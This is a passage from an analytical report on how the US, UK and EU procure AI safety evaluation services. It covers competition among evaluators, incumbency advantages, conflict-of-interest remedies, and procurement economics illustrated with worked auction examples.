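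Bidders did not all start on equal terms, even though there was no incumbent. NIST had surveyed the market the previous autumn, so a firm that replied had several months to prepare before the April notice. In the notice, NIST also said its AI centre coordinated closely with organisations that develop and run such tests, which were the most likely bidders. A company that had never dealt with the centre had to rely on the published documents for information that others may have heard in conversation. Under American law this is almost certainly an ordinary advantage.

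A firm that also answered NIST's surveys on hacking and on AI models that do AI research would have had three chances to suggest minimum specifications. If NIST copied one of its replies into a work statement, a rival that could not see the replies would struggle to find hard facts for a protest.

NIST also warned bidders that it had not yet obtained the approvals required by a presidential order on government efficiency. It could cancel the competition if it did not get them, and it would not reimburse the cost of bidding. A company of Deloitte's size can afford a wasted bid more easily than a small laboratory can, so a purchase that might be cancelled may favour established contractors even if nobody has done the work before.

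#### What the agreements are worth

NIST's award notice gives a single ceiling of $3 million, probably for all five agreements together. If the centre spent all of it evenly over five suppliers and five years, each would receive $120,000 a year. That might pay for a set of questions but probably not for an uplift study with 200 participants. If the ceiling applies to each agreement separately, each supplier could receive an average of $600,000 a year.

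On the lower figure, the money may matter less to a supplier than the record of government work that comes with it.

A basic ordering agreement is not a contract, although each order under it is. The codified FAR forbids agencies from using such agreements to restrict competition, and requires contracting officers to obtain competition before placing an order. A sixth laboratory could therefore ask to compete. But a scientist at the centre who needs a test quickly will probably start with the five organisations whose terms NIST has already settled.

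If the centre gives nearly all its orders to one supplier, that supplier will be the only real incumbent at the next competition, and the other four will know little more than an outsider does. If several suppliers build and run tests, NIST will have a choice of bidders that know the existing material.

### Eighteen bids in Britain

DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) is the award notice for a contract dated 1 July 2025. The AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted a partner for research and evaluations on hacking and on what AI systems can do without supervision. DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, including the winner, Rethink Priorities UK, which belongs to a research organisation that also studies subjects such as animal welfare and global health.

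DSIT ran the competition through a dynamic purchasing system, an electronic list of approved suppliers that new firms can join at any time. For each contract, the buyer invites offers only from suppliers on the relevant part of the list, so an American evaluator that had never joined would not have received an invitation.

This arrangement also makes the notice easy to misread. DSIT filed it under "award of a contract without prior publication", the same heading it used for its direct award to Turing Innovations. Anyone who counted notices by heading would put a purchase with 18 bidders in the same group as a purchase with one.

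#### How the scoring treats experience

DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value (wider public benefits such as training or jobs) 10%. These weights matter to an incumbent because its experience will usually count towards its quality score.

Suppose Calder and Rusk, the fictional evaluators, bid under these weights and score the same for social value. Calder gets 80 out of 100 for quality and Rusk gets 70, so Calder leads by seven weighted marks. Under a common British formula, the cheapest bidder gets all 20 price marks and the others get fewer in proportion. If Rusk is the cheapest, Calder can charge about 54% more and still tie. In the CORDIS case, the Commission divided quality by price. Under that formula, Calder could charge only 14% more and still tie.

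The high weight for quality makes sense for an agency that needs a reliable test. It also means a newcomer cannot win mainly on price and has to persuade the bid scorers that its plan is as good as an experienced team's.

#### Value and earlier suppliers

DSIT initially estimated the contract at £2.5 million, half its final value. The notice does not explain the difference. The Institute's other notices often give a range of values, so £2.5 million and £5 million may be the bottom and top of a range that bidders knew about. If firms knew only the lower figure, some that did not bid might have bid for a £5 million contract.

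The Institute had bought cyber evaluation before. Early in 2024, DSIT gave Pattern Labs a contract for "Cyber Evaluation, Safeguarding Analysis and Advisory work", to be done from the United States, and stated that no other company could supply the services. The entry from the AI Safety Institute (2024), as the Institute was then called, has the same description and lists a value of £293,151 and dates of 1 February to 25 April.

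Seventeen months after that contract began, 18 organisations bid for a second contract on cyber and autonomous capabilities. This casts doubt on the claim that only one organisation could do such work, but does not disprove it. The market had grown, the second contract was broader, and some of the bidders may not have been capable. DSIT did not name the losing bidders, so it is unclear from the notice whether Pattern Labs was one of them.

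### The Commission's six lots

The AI Office's tender is the largest of the three, with a total of €9,080,000 according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year over three years, to be shared within the winning team.

Each of the first five lots covers one kind of risk. The third covers loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. The fifth covers sociotechnical risk, which BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* describes as including societal disruption and the erosion of democratic processes. Under the sixth lot, the Commission buys software and cloud support for running complex tests of AI agents, whichever risk is being tested.

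Contractors on at least four of the lots have identified themselves:

| Lot | Risk | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | FAR.AI leads, with SecureBio and SaferAI. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Capgemini leads, with Wavestone and the French testing laboratory LNE. |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI is a subcontractor for red-teaming. |
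| 5 | Sociotechnical | Technopolis Group, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. |

The entries for cyber and sociotechnical risk are inferences, although fairly safe ones. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* does not name the tender or the lot, but it lists the same tasks as the Commission's call, including modelling cyber risks, building evaluation tools and making assessments on demand. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) also gives no lot number, but its title refers to technical assistance for AI safety and sociotechnical risk.

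The teams did not start together. Technopolis's work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. FAR.AI announced its three-year contract on 2 February. News of Capgemini's selection came only in November (Hancock, 2026, *Capgemini soll EU-Projekt zu KI-Risiken führen*, Dow Jones). The reason for the gap isn't public, but the Office will probably have the cyber team's thresholds later than the others as a result.

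When these contracts end, NIST may have several bidders who know the earlier work, because it chose five suppliers for one field. The Commission apparently chose one team for each risk, so only one group in each lot will know the earlier work. Its members could bid against each other, for instance SecureBio or SaferAI against FAR.AI, and each would bring some of the same knowledge. But a laboratory outside the team would depend on what the Commission shared.

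The European Commission's short notice of the tender contains no terms on conflicts of interest, but buyers normally put those in the full specifications. Article 143 of the Financial Regulation, including its rule on professional conflicting interests, applies in any case.

### From direct award to competition: Faculty

Faculty, a London AI company, received its first contract for this work without competition. DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) is the notice for the £487,325 direct award from the government's AI taskforce, which later became the Institute. Apart from repeating the title, DSIT described the work only as "Link to a unique capability Faculty have" and did not identify the capability. It listed price as the sole award criterion, although it had only one offer.

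Contracts Finder (2023), a government register of contracts, lists 5 September 2023 as the closing date for offers, the award date and the start date. The work ended on 3 November, the day after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the entry includes a link about the summit, so Faculty was probably helping to prepare for it. The price comes to about £8,100 a day over 60 days.

The summit's fixed date explains the hurry better than the choice of supplier. DSIT justified the award on technical grounds, not urgency, and also gave technical reasons for its awards to Pattern Labs and Turing Innovations over the next six months. The three direct awards totalled about £940,000, and DSIT justified each with almost the same sentence.

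Faculty won its next contract through the list of approved suppliers. AISI (2024) hired it for £298,630 to map how attackers could get around the safeguards of selected closed-source AI systems, whose developers keep their inner workings private. Bids were due by 16 September 2024, AISI awarded the contract a month later, and the work ran from 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025. The notice does not give the number of bids. The rules for such lists required the Institute to invite every supplier in the relevant category, so Faculty probably had competitors.

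Faculty's history shows that a firm can win a competed contract after an uncompeted one, but not that the first contract led to the second. Faculty had worked for other parts of government before the taskforce existed, so it did not need the 2023 award to establish a public sector record. The notices are too vague to show whether the two jobs required the same skills. Faculty's price was almost at the bottom of the notice's range of £298,000 to £900,000. This could mean that Faculty knew the buyer and could estimate costs closely, or that it bid low because it expected competition.

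The scoring reports would be better evidence, but DSIT does not publish its scoring. The direct award helped Faculty if officials gave it extra marks for the 2023 work, but may have made little difference if they preferred its plan on technical grounds. An American agency would have to explain some of its scoring to a losing bidder that protested.

Faculty and Rethink Priorities are also only two cases, and they won competitions for different work. The Institute had hired Faculty before, but Rethink Priorities may have been new to it.

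### Suppliers that work for several governments

SecureBio described its part in the European contract as its second major government award for biological evaluations. It came less than six months after the American one. SecureBio will fit existing tests, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework, write new ones to fill gaps, and measure how human experts perform on them.

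The American agreement will probably help SecureBio in Europe as evidence of experience, and neither system bars a firm from citing work for a foreign government. Any advantage from what SecureBio learned at NIST is harder to correct, because the *CORDIS* rule requires the Commission to share only what it can easily share, and the Commission does not have NIST's internal papers. The duty to level the competition applies to each buyer separately, but a small group of evaluators carries knowledge from one buyer to another.

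Buyers benefit too, because a test that SecureBio has already used with one government will probably contain fewer mistakes when the next one uses it. But if two governments rely on the same team's idea of what counts as a dangerous biological ability, they may miss the same things.

Four months before the announcement of the European consortium, DSIT hired SaferAI to review the Institute's risk assessment methods, in the small direct award discussed earlier. SaferAI contributes expertise in AI governance and risk modelling to the consortium. It has therefore seen from the inside how the UK government assesses AI risk, and is helping the Commission build its own system. The Commission could reasonably regard that experience as a reason to hire it. Rivals would have a stronger objection if SaferAI had seen the Institute's plans for future purchases and then bid for one.

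FAR.AI has work in two lots of the same tender. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it leads the team on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and will also do red-teaming on harmful manipulation. If the Commission renews the lots together, FAR.AI will know what officials wanted changed in the reports on both subjects.

Technopolis had helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to how providers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act. The Office was still drafting the Code when it announced the tender. Technopolis describes its new contract as building on that earlier work, which sounds like ordinary experience. It would be more serious if the specifications for the sociotechnical lot had drawn on material Technopolis prepared, because the Commission would then have had to share that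 material with other bidders. The final Code requires providers to assess four named risks, and sociotechnical risk is not one of them, so its text, at least, gave Technopolis no obvious advantage.

### Contracts that could shape the next requirement

In some of these purchases, the buyer pays the supplier for work that influences what the buyer will want next. The European lots are the clearest example, because the same teams run the workshops on thresholds and build the Commission's private tests. By the end of 2028, a contractor may have helped set the standard, built the test that applies it and learned how recent models perform.

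If the Commission reuses those thresholds at renewal, the relevant material should be easier to share than in most cases of prior involvement, because the workshops have to produce documents. The private tools are harder to share because distributing them would weaken them.

The supplier of the sixth lot's software could gain a less obvious advantage if the Commission later requires every test to run on that software, because the supplier would have set a technical condition for all the other evaluators. The Commission could avoid this by owning the interface and publishing its specification.

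#### A new European tender in 2027

A new tender may test these rules before the lots end. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) went to EU governments in July. *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026), from the Portuguese business outlet ECO, quotes the Commission's plan for a separate tender to set up an evaluation capacity in the EU. The new body would cover cybersecurity and should be operating in 2027. It would support the AI Office's regulatory work and help AI companies meet their obligations.

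The cyber team that Capgemini leads would be an obvious bidder. The Commission announced its plan four months before news of the team's selection, so the team's contract work did not prompt the plan. But officials may still be writing the specifications while the team models cyber risks for the same Office. If they use the team's risk model to describe what the new body must test, Article 143 would require them to give the other bidders the relevant information.

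The plan could also narrow the field by location. The Commission wants the tender because most of the main external evaluators are based outside the EU, and it would like some of that expertise and infrastructure inside. A location condition would favour European firms such as Capgemini over American ones such as FAR.AI and SecureBio. It would be the buyer's policy choice rather than a requirement shaped by an evaluator, and excluded firms would have to challenge the policy.

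#### British and American contracts

Faculty's 2024 contract could also affect later purchases. The Institute wanted a partner that would be "directly contributing key information to AISI's models of system security", and those threat models are likely to determine which attacks a future red-teaming contract has to cover. AISI's *Frontier AI Safeguards Threat Modelling Partnership* (2024), which has the same deadline and contract dates, was to enrich the same team's threat models and its classifications of attacks and safeguards. If the Institute used different suppliers for the two contracts, it could check each firm's view against the other's.

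AISI (2024) included no special terms in Faculty's order form, so any restriction on later bids would have to come from the list's standard terms or the specification. The form also names two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa.

SaferAI's review of methods cost less than £64,000, but if the Institute accepted a recommendation from it on how to calculate risk, later suppliers might have to follow that recommendation in contracts worth millions. Small advisory contracts are easy to overlook because British law applies its full rules according to a contract's value, which is a poor measure of how much the advice will affect later purchases.

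The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, could be much more influential. *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a notice on Find Tender, covers the laboratory's £10.5 million contract, which runs from April 2026 to March 2030. If the centre develops methods that ministries then cite in calls for bids, the laboratory could bid for work under a standard it helped write. The notice records that the buyer prepared a conflicts assessment but doesn't include its findings.

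NIST's agreements and Rethink Priorities' contract are harder to classify because their descriptions are broad. NIST asked for resources for "various aspects" of assessing models, as needed. A supplier that only writes questions has not defined a later purchase, but one that takes an order for a threat model may have defined one. The contracting officer therefore has to look at each order, as the stalled conflict-of-interest rule of January 2025 would require.

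A losing bidder may not think any of this is worth a legal challenge. If NIST's ceiling covers all five suppliers, a contested protest could cost more than a single supplier would receive in a year, and the loser would be complaining about an agency it hopes to work for. Terms that favor a contractor in 2028 or 2030 also do no visible harm to its rivals when the first contract begins, and by the time the harm is clear, the deadline for objecting to those terms will have passed.

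### Work outside ordinary procurement

Evaluators can gain similar advantages from arrangements other than purchases of their services, such as CAISI's research partnership with Scale AI. CAISI also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying data that its owner keeps private. If CAISI later required bidders to use OpenMined's software, the drafting rule might not apply, for the same reason as with Scale AI.

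Grants raise the same problem, usually in a milder form. The government supports a researcher's own project instead of buying something for itself, so it has less reason to turn the result directly into a work statement.

#### Agreements with AI developers

CAISI also has agreements with the companies whose models it tests. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that in 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards so that testers can look for national security risks. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

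These agreements could make competition among evaluators fairer. If the government negotiates access, it may be able to pass that access to whichever supplier wins, which would reduce the advantage of a firm that has its own arrangement with a developer. This depends on whether developers allow contractors to take part, and the report mentions only evaluators from across government.

They also give the centre a large stock of results. A contractor that saw other teams' results would have an unfair advantage. An agency can prevent this by showing each contractor only the results of its own tests, or by giving all bidders a summary.

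#### A fund with a private administrator

Britain has also bought evaluations through an intermediary. AISI hired Smarter Society for £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025 (AISI, 2025). The Institute wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it could run. Its notice does not separate the company's fee from the money for evaluators. The £2.3 million probably includes both, since it seems too much for about five months of administration alone.

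An evaluator that applies to such a fund deals with the administrator instead of the ministry. If the administrator is a private company with no public duties of its own, a rejected applicant may have no procurement claim against it. Ministries may accept this because a fund can support many small teams faster than a series of competitions could. Evaluators can use the fund to build a record of government-funded work before they first bid for a contract.

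Applicants also have to describe their methods and prices, so the administrator would have an unfair advantage if it later bid against them, much as Alon had when it could look up NetStar-1's hourly rates. A ministry could require the administrator to stay out of the evaluation market for a time and to use applications only to run the fund.

Rivals also learned about the contract late. The Institute published the notice on 9 October 2025, almost a year after the award and six months after the work had ended.

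#### Workshops on who is qualified

The AI Office is consulting evaluators on the standards they will have to meet. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an online workshop in July 2026. The Office invited applications and selected 20 organisations, partly for their experience of evaluating AI models. The 19 that attended commented on a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and their financial and managerial independence from AI companies.

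The scoring system's immediate purpose is to judge the evaluators that AI companies use to meet their legal duties, so the workshop was not preparation for a purchase. But an official could easily borrow from the scoring system when writing criteria for the next tender. Experienced evaluators would then have helped to shape the criteria for experience, and firms with AI companies as clients the criteria for independence. The Office reduced this risk by hearing from 19 organisations instead of one and by publishing a report that any later bidder can read.

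The next workshop, planned for January 2027, may give individual firms more influence. Its subject is embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators have much the same access as employees to an AI company's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites proposals on how to do this. Officials will choose participants based on their proposals, combine the submissions into one document, and let participants comment on it before the workshop.

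The call cites a white paper by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, as an example of the approach. GovAI is also a subcontractor to FAR.AI in the Commission's own tender. This overlap is not improper, since the white paper is public, but it shows how few organisations supply both the ideas and the services.

Two questions in the call are directly relevant to future competitions. One is how to credit evaluators for confidential work, which was also the issue in Tata American's protest. The other is what extra safeguards embedded evaluators might need to stay independent, such as rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, during which a person or firm may not take certain kinds of work.

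## Ways to reduce an advantage and what they cost

A buyer can reduce a bidder's advantage in many ways, including a cooling-off period, but each works on only some advantages. Barring Calder from bidding, for example, would not help Rusk estimate the cost of work it has never done. Several measures also involve disclosing more information, which is awkward when the buyer keeps its tests secret.

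### More information and more time

Disclosure removes unequal access to information. If Calder has read an internal paper about the agency's testing plans, the agency can send it to every bidder, which costs almost nothing if the paper is not sensitive. Under the January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register, American contracting officers would ask possible bidders in the first notice of a purchase whether they had unequal access to relevant information. For an order under a basic ordering agreement like NIST's, they would ask the firms that hold the agreements. Officers could disqualify a firm for unequal access only if no other remedy was appropriate.

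An agency can disclose less to bidders when its test questions must stay secret. If 18 organisations bid, as they did for the British contract in 2025, and each sent four people to a secure reading room, 72 people would see the questions, although only the winning team would need them for the work. Scoring outline bids first and admitting only three finalists would cut that number to 12 but lengthen the competition.

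Alternatively, the agency could give every bidder the same planning assumptions, for example that the winner will replace 100 of the 300 questions and that each new one takes a virologist six hours. Rusk could then calculate a price without seeing the questions. But if Calder knows that only 60 need replacing, it can undercut Rusk without making a loss. To avoid this, the agency can ask for a price per replacement question and pay only for the number the winner replaces. Even then, Calder could quote a low price for questions and a high one for test runs if it expects the agency to order more runs than it estimated.

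Disclosure helps less when the advantage comes from confidential access to models, because the agency cannot pass on what a developer showed Calder in private. It can only promise to arrange access for the winner, if the developer agrees.

Extra bidding time lets a newcomer read the material, recruit specialists and find partners. *Government procurement and international trade* (McAfee and McMillan, 1989) lists short deadlines among the covert methods that some governments used to favour domestic suppliers. A longer deadline delays the purchase, however. If Calder's contract runs out in the meantime, the agency may need to give Calder a bridge contract, which brings it more income and experience. A longer deadline does not risk exposing secret questions, but it helps bidders little if they have nothing new to read.

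### Firewalls

A firewall separates employees who hold sensitive information from those who prepare a bid. It reduces unequal access without showing rivals anything, so it suits secret questions and confidential models better than disclosure does. Under the 2025 proposal, a bidder would have to certify that it had kept its firewall intact, or explain the breach. This would encourage firms to set up firewalls before they need them. The winner in NetStar-1 had to rely on statements its staff made after the event.

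A small evaluator may not have enough people to staff both sides of a firewall. If the four Calder scientists who read the agency's papers cannot work on the bid, Calder has to bid without the people who know the test best. A consultancy as large as Deloitte could find substitutes more easily.

A firewall does little about biased ground rules, because Calder's bid team benefits from a favourable threshold even if it never speaks to the colleagues who proposed it. It also does not remove impaired objectivity, since Calder still earns money from the AI developer Orrin. For that problem, the proposal suggests giving the affected work to a subcontractor without a conflict. Rusk could test Orrin's models while Calder tests the others, as long as Calder has no influence over how Rusk does it. The agency would then have to show the secret questions to a second team and check that both teams mark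 answers the same way.

### Dividing the work

An agency can reduce the risk of biased ground rules by paying several authors to draft a requirement independently, and it should choose them from firms that sell different kinds of test. This adds fees, and officials need time to reconcile the drafts. If the authors disagree about a technical point, officials need the expertise they were trying to buy in order to settle it. Keeping test questions secret is a problem only if the authors need to see the existing ones. The proposal also suggests work statements that leave contractors no room for subjective judgement, but judgement is much of what an agency buys from an AI evaluator.

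**Hiring separate firms to design and run a test** means that the designer does not gain by making a test that only it can run. It also gives the agency a second opinion, since the firm running the test may notice flaws that the designer would rather not report. But designers learn which questions are too easy by reading models' answers, so a designer who never sees any will improve the test more slowly. Two firms also have access to the secret questions. Fewer people need access to unreleased models, although a designer without any access may misjudge how hard the questions should be.

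Under **limits on future contracts**, Calder could advise on the threshold but could not bid for the first contract that uses it. This removes both the advantage and Calder's reason to slant its advice, and it works despite secrecy. The drawback is that the agency loses a bidder, or loses an adviser if Calder refuses the advisory work, as Lucent did when it stopped helping the Army. Either loss is serious in a field with three capable firms.

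### Several winners

If an agency hires two evaluators for the same subject, it can compare their results, and neither will be the only experienced bidder next time. A leak from one firm also would not spoil a test that the other wrote separately. But the agency pays for duplicated work. If designing a test costs $400,000, two tests cost $800,000 before anyone runs them. Developers may also be less willing to give two teams access to an unreleased model.

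A losing bidder can rarely force an agency to make more than one award. In 2021, NASA awarded one lunar lander contract after planning to award two. The losing bidders protested, arguing that a single award would reduce competition for later work, as PubKGroup reports. GAO denied the protests because the call for proposals had made the number of awards depend on funding.

### Paid handover

In a paid handover, the agency might pay Calder to spend six weeks teaching Rusk's staff to run the test. This reduces Rusk's starting costs, and Rusk can offer a lower price if the call for bids promises the handover. The method suits secret tests because only the winner sees the questions. A developer that has approved Calder's staff may still need to approve Rusk's, which can take time. During the handover the agency also pays two firms for one job, the expense that the EU court would not impose on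 the Commission in the CORDIS case.

The agency must also decide whether to count the cost of the handover when it compares prices. American agencies argued about this in the late 1970s, when changing computer supplier often meant rewriting programs. Many users believed that the General Services Administration (GSA) ignored this cost, and complained that the omission led to unnecessary switching. *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1990) showed that ignoring the cost could save money.

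Suppose a handover from Calder, the incumbent, to Rusk costs the agency $80,000. Calder can do the work for $900,000 and Rusk for $1 million, and each firm knows the other's cost. If the agency adds the handover to Rusk's bid, Calder can charge almost $1,080,000 and win. If the agency ignores the handover, Calder has to bid below $1 million to win, which saves the agency about $80,000.

Now suppose Rusk is the cheaper firm. If the agency counts the $80,000 handover cost when it compares bids, Rusk must bid under $920,000 to beat Calder's $1 million, and the agency pays just under $1 million in total. If the agency ignores the handover cost, Rusk can bid almost $1 million, and the agency pays almost $1,080,000 in total.

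Ignoring switching costs therefore benefits the agency when the incumbent is usually the cheaper supplier. When the incumbent is cheaper only some of the time, counting part of the switching cost can be best. In one of Cabral and Greenstein's examples, half the offices already used the costlier supplier, and the best policy was to count about a fifth of the switching cost. An agency can benefit only if bidders believe it will keep to the policy even when switching turns out to be wasteful.

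### Government ownership of test items and code

If the agency owns the questions, marking keys and code, it can use several of the other measures without Calder's consent and pay someone else to repair the test. The agency has to buy these rights in the first contract, and Calder will charge more for anything it could have sold elsewhere. The extra charge for secret questions should be modest, because Calder could not have sold them to others without spoiling the test. Calder probably uses the same software to run tests for all its clients, so ownership of it would probably cost more. A licence that lets the agency and its later contractors use the software would usually be enough.

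Government ownership does not transfer skill, and a government can own access to a developer's model only if the developer grants it. Ownership also gives Calder less reason to write clear instructions, since a rival may use them.

### The NASA balloon contract

An agency can also make part of an incumbent's cost advantage irrelevant to the competition. GAO's *New Mexico State University* (2014) concerned NASA's contract to launch and recover scientific balloons. The university had done this work for more than 25 years and had been the only bidder in the previous competition. Its exclusive agreement with Raven/Aerostar, the only manufacturer of balloons that met NASA's needs, gave it a lower price on balloons than any competitor could get. Two potential rivals told NASA that they could not compete effectively against this arrangement.

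To address this, NASA required every bidder to use the same figures, known as "plug numbers", for ten categories of cost, including balloons, helium, freight and equipment. These figures came to about $69.2 million, and bidders competed on the rest. The university protested that NASA had taken away an advantage it had properly earned.

GAO denied the protest. It repeated that agencies generally do not have to neutralise an incumbent's advantage, but held that they may choose a scoring method that makes bidding more feasible for others. It noted that an agency may even exclude a bidder when necessary to develop a second source, and NASA had done much less.

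The standard figures also made up for the other bidders' lack of cost data. NASA could have helped them by publishing the university's past costs, but the university insisted that those costs were proprietary. GAO would not let the university withhold the data and also require its rivals to bid without that information.

An agency buying AI evaluations could use the same method for costs that do not depend much on who wins. Suppose Calder gets computing time at a discount. The agency could tell all bidders to assume $150,000 for computing, which would remove the discount from the comparison without revealing any secret question. If the agency then repaid the winner's actual computing costs, it would pay any extra cost of choosing Rusk. The method works poorly for staff time, because the hours needed to write a good question depend on who writes it.

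### Why favouring the weaker bidder can save money

NASA levelled one part of the competition. Economic theory suggests that a buyer who cares only about price should sometimes go further and favour the weaker bidder. The result comes from Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981), which studies a seller who does not know how much each bidder would pay. McAfee and McMillan adapted it to a government that does not know its suppliers' costs. They modelled domestic and foreign firms, but the mathematics also applies to an incumbent and an entrant.

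The buyer should choose the firm with the lowest value of *c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*), provided that this value rises with cost. Here *c* is the firm's cost, *F*(*c*) is the probability that a firm of its type has a cost of *c* or less, and *f*(*c*) is the density of costs at *c*, which measures how likely costs near *c* are. Firms do not reveal their costs directly, but the buyer can set the rules so that it can infer them from the bids.

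The second term arises because the buyer does not know a firm's cost. If the buyer raises the highest price it will accept from a firm, the firm can do the work in a few more cases, in proportion to *f*(*c*). But the buyer also pays more in every case where the firm would have accepted less, in proportion to *F*(*c*). The ratio *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) is therefore small when the firm's cost is near the bottom of its possible range and large when it is near the top.

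Suppose the incumbent's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $800,000 to $1.2 million, and the entrant's anywhere from $1 million to $1.4 million. *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) is then the distance between a firm's cost and the lowest cost it could have. An incumbent with a cost of $950,000 is $150,000 above its minimum, so the buyer ranks it at $1.1 million. An entrant with a cost of $1 million is at its minimum, so the buyer ranks it at $1 million and chooses it, even though its cost is $50,000 higher.

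In general, the entrant wins if its cost is less than $100,000 above the incumbent's. This $100,000 preference is half the gap between the two firms' lowest possible costs, and it doesn't depend on how many firms of each type compete.

The effect on price depends on how the buyer sets the payment. Assume that the buyer pays the winner the highest price at which that firm would still have won, but never pays the incumbent more than $1.2 million, the most the work could cost the incumbent.

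- If the incumbent's cost is $950,000 and the entrant's is $1 million, the incumbent wins without a preference and receives $1 million. With the preference, the entrant wins and receives $1,050,000, so the buyer loses $50,000.
- If the entrant's cost is $1.2 million instead, the incumbent wins either way. It receives $1.2 million without the preference but only $1.1 million with it, so the buyer saves $100,000.

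Averaged over all possible costs, the savings are larger than the losses:

| | No preference | $100,000 preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the entrant wins | 12.5% | 28.1% |
| Chance that the costlier firm wins | 0% | 15.6% |
| Winner's average cost | $992,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average price paid | $1,158,000 | $1,144,000 |

The preference saves the buyer about $15,000, or 1.3%, even though the work costs the winner about $8,000 more. The savings come from the incumbent's profit, which falls by about $43,000 on average because the incumbent wins less often and can't charge as much for its advantage. The entrant's average profit rises by about $20,000. If many firms of each type compete, they already force prices down, so a preference saves almost nothing.

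McAfee and McMillan's own simulations gave similarly modest savings, from about 0.2% to 2.4% with two to four firms of each type. With 15 of each, any preference from zero to 25% changed the price by at most 0.07%. In one simulation, the buyer mistakenly gave a 25% preference to the cheaper firms, and its costs rose by 9.6%. When the stronger firms were excluded and two weaker firms remained, the expected price was 25% to 55% higher than if two stronger firms had also competed under a 10% handicap. On price alone, this is a good argument for handicapping a firm like Calder before barring it, though a handicap would not make its advice impartial.

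Governments already give preferences for other reasons. In the 1980s, American civilian agencies would accept a domestic bid up to 6% above the lowest foreign one. A preference for newcomers would be harder to defend in Europe, where the equal treatment principle would probably prevent a buyer from giving newcomers more help than they need to offset the incumbent's real advantage.

### Incentives to invest

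A preference for entrants can discourage the incumbent from improving the work. Laffont and Tirole's *Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment and Bidding Parity* (1987 working paper, published as a journal article in 1988) models a buyer that hires one firm for a first period and can replace it in the second. The incumbent can invest money or effort in the first period to reduce later costs. The buyer sees the total cost but cannot tell how much of it was investment.

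They found three effects, which work in different directions. The incumbent has too little reason to make an investment that would also help a successor, because it may lose the contract and leave the benefit to a rival. In that case, the buyer should favour the incumbent at renewal. Calder's documentation of its marking method is an investment of this kind.

If the investment is useful only to the incumbent, it gives that firm a cost advantage over equally able rivals, as in the auction example, and the buyer should favour the entrant. Calder's private experience of getting the best performance out of a model is closer to this case.

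The remaining effect applies when a firm gains skill by working hard during the first contract. An efficient firm may be tempted to work less and blame high costs on the difficulty of the job. It has less reason to do this if it expects to keep the contract, because it would also lose skill that would be profitable later. This is a reason to favour the incumbent.

The buyer should favour the incumbent if a successor could use all of the incumbent's investment, and the entrant if only the incumbent could use it. If the buyer can observe the investment, it should favour neither. Laffont and Tirole were rather pessimistic about replacing incumbents after large investments, because replacement is most attractive when the successor can use the investment, which is when the buyer should favour the incumbent. *Highway to Sell* (Bontems, Calmette and Martimort, 2025) examines a similar problem for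 French motorway concessions that are about to end.

This creates a tension with government ownership. An agency that owns Calder's questions and code has made the investment transferable, so it may need to improve Calder's chances of renewal or pay for the investment directly. If the agency paid separately for each question and each set of instructions, it could see some of the investment. In one version of their model, Laffont and Tirole also suggest paying a replaced incumbent a cancellation fee, which is larger for an efficient firm than for an inefficient one.

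### Evidence from federal computer purchases

Greenstein's working paper *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (1990), published in a journal in 1993, examined how often incumbents won in practice. Greenstein compared inventories of federal computers to find general-purpose mainframes that agencies bought between 1972 and 1983. The main analysis included only offices that had previously used no more than one supplier. It covered 559 to 613 purchases, depending on how it treated two manufacturers that had left the industry. Greenstein used a statistical model to estimate the chance that an office would choose each of five suppliers, given what it already owned, the size of the new machine and the type of agency.

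Offices tended to return to their existing supplier. Before adjustment for these factors, 84% of purchases by offices with a Honeywell machine went to Honeywell again, compared with 73% for Univac, 60% for Burroughs and 46% for Control Data. After the adjustment, having one of a supplier's systems still predicted buying from it again, but the amount the office had invested in that supplier generally did not.

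IBM was an exception. Its repeat rate was 56%, while private buyers were about 90% loyal to it. Observers suspected that federal rules were biased against IBM, but Greenstein found another explanation. Many offices had old IBM computers, such as the 1400 series, whose programs were hard to move to newer models. Offices with IBM's newer 360 and 370 machines chose IBM again about as often as other suppliers' customers chose theirs.

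Compatibility therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as incumbency. An incumbent AI evaluator could gain a similar advantage if the agency wanted new scores to be comparable with old ones and no other evaluator could produce them. The agency could reduce that advantage by owning the test and publishing the format of the results.

The study could not separate the cost of switching suppliers from an office's satisfaction with its current one, and neutralising measures are useful mainly against switching costs. Some federal mainframe purchases were also not competitive. Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, found that the value of a purchase and the extent of competition among suppliers influenced whether agencies opened it to competition. Some repeat purchases may therefore have happened only because no other supplier had the chance to bid.

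### Where the assumptions fail for AI evaluation

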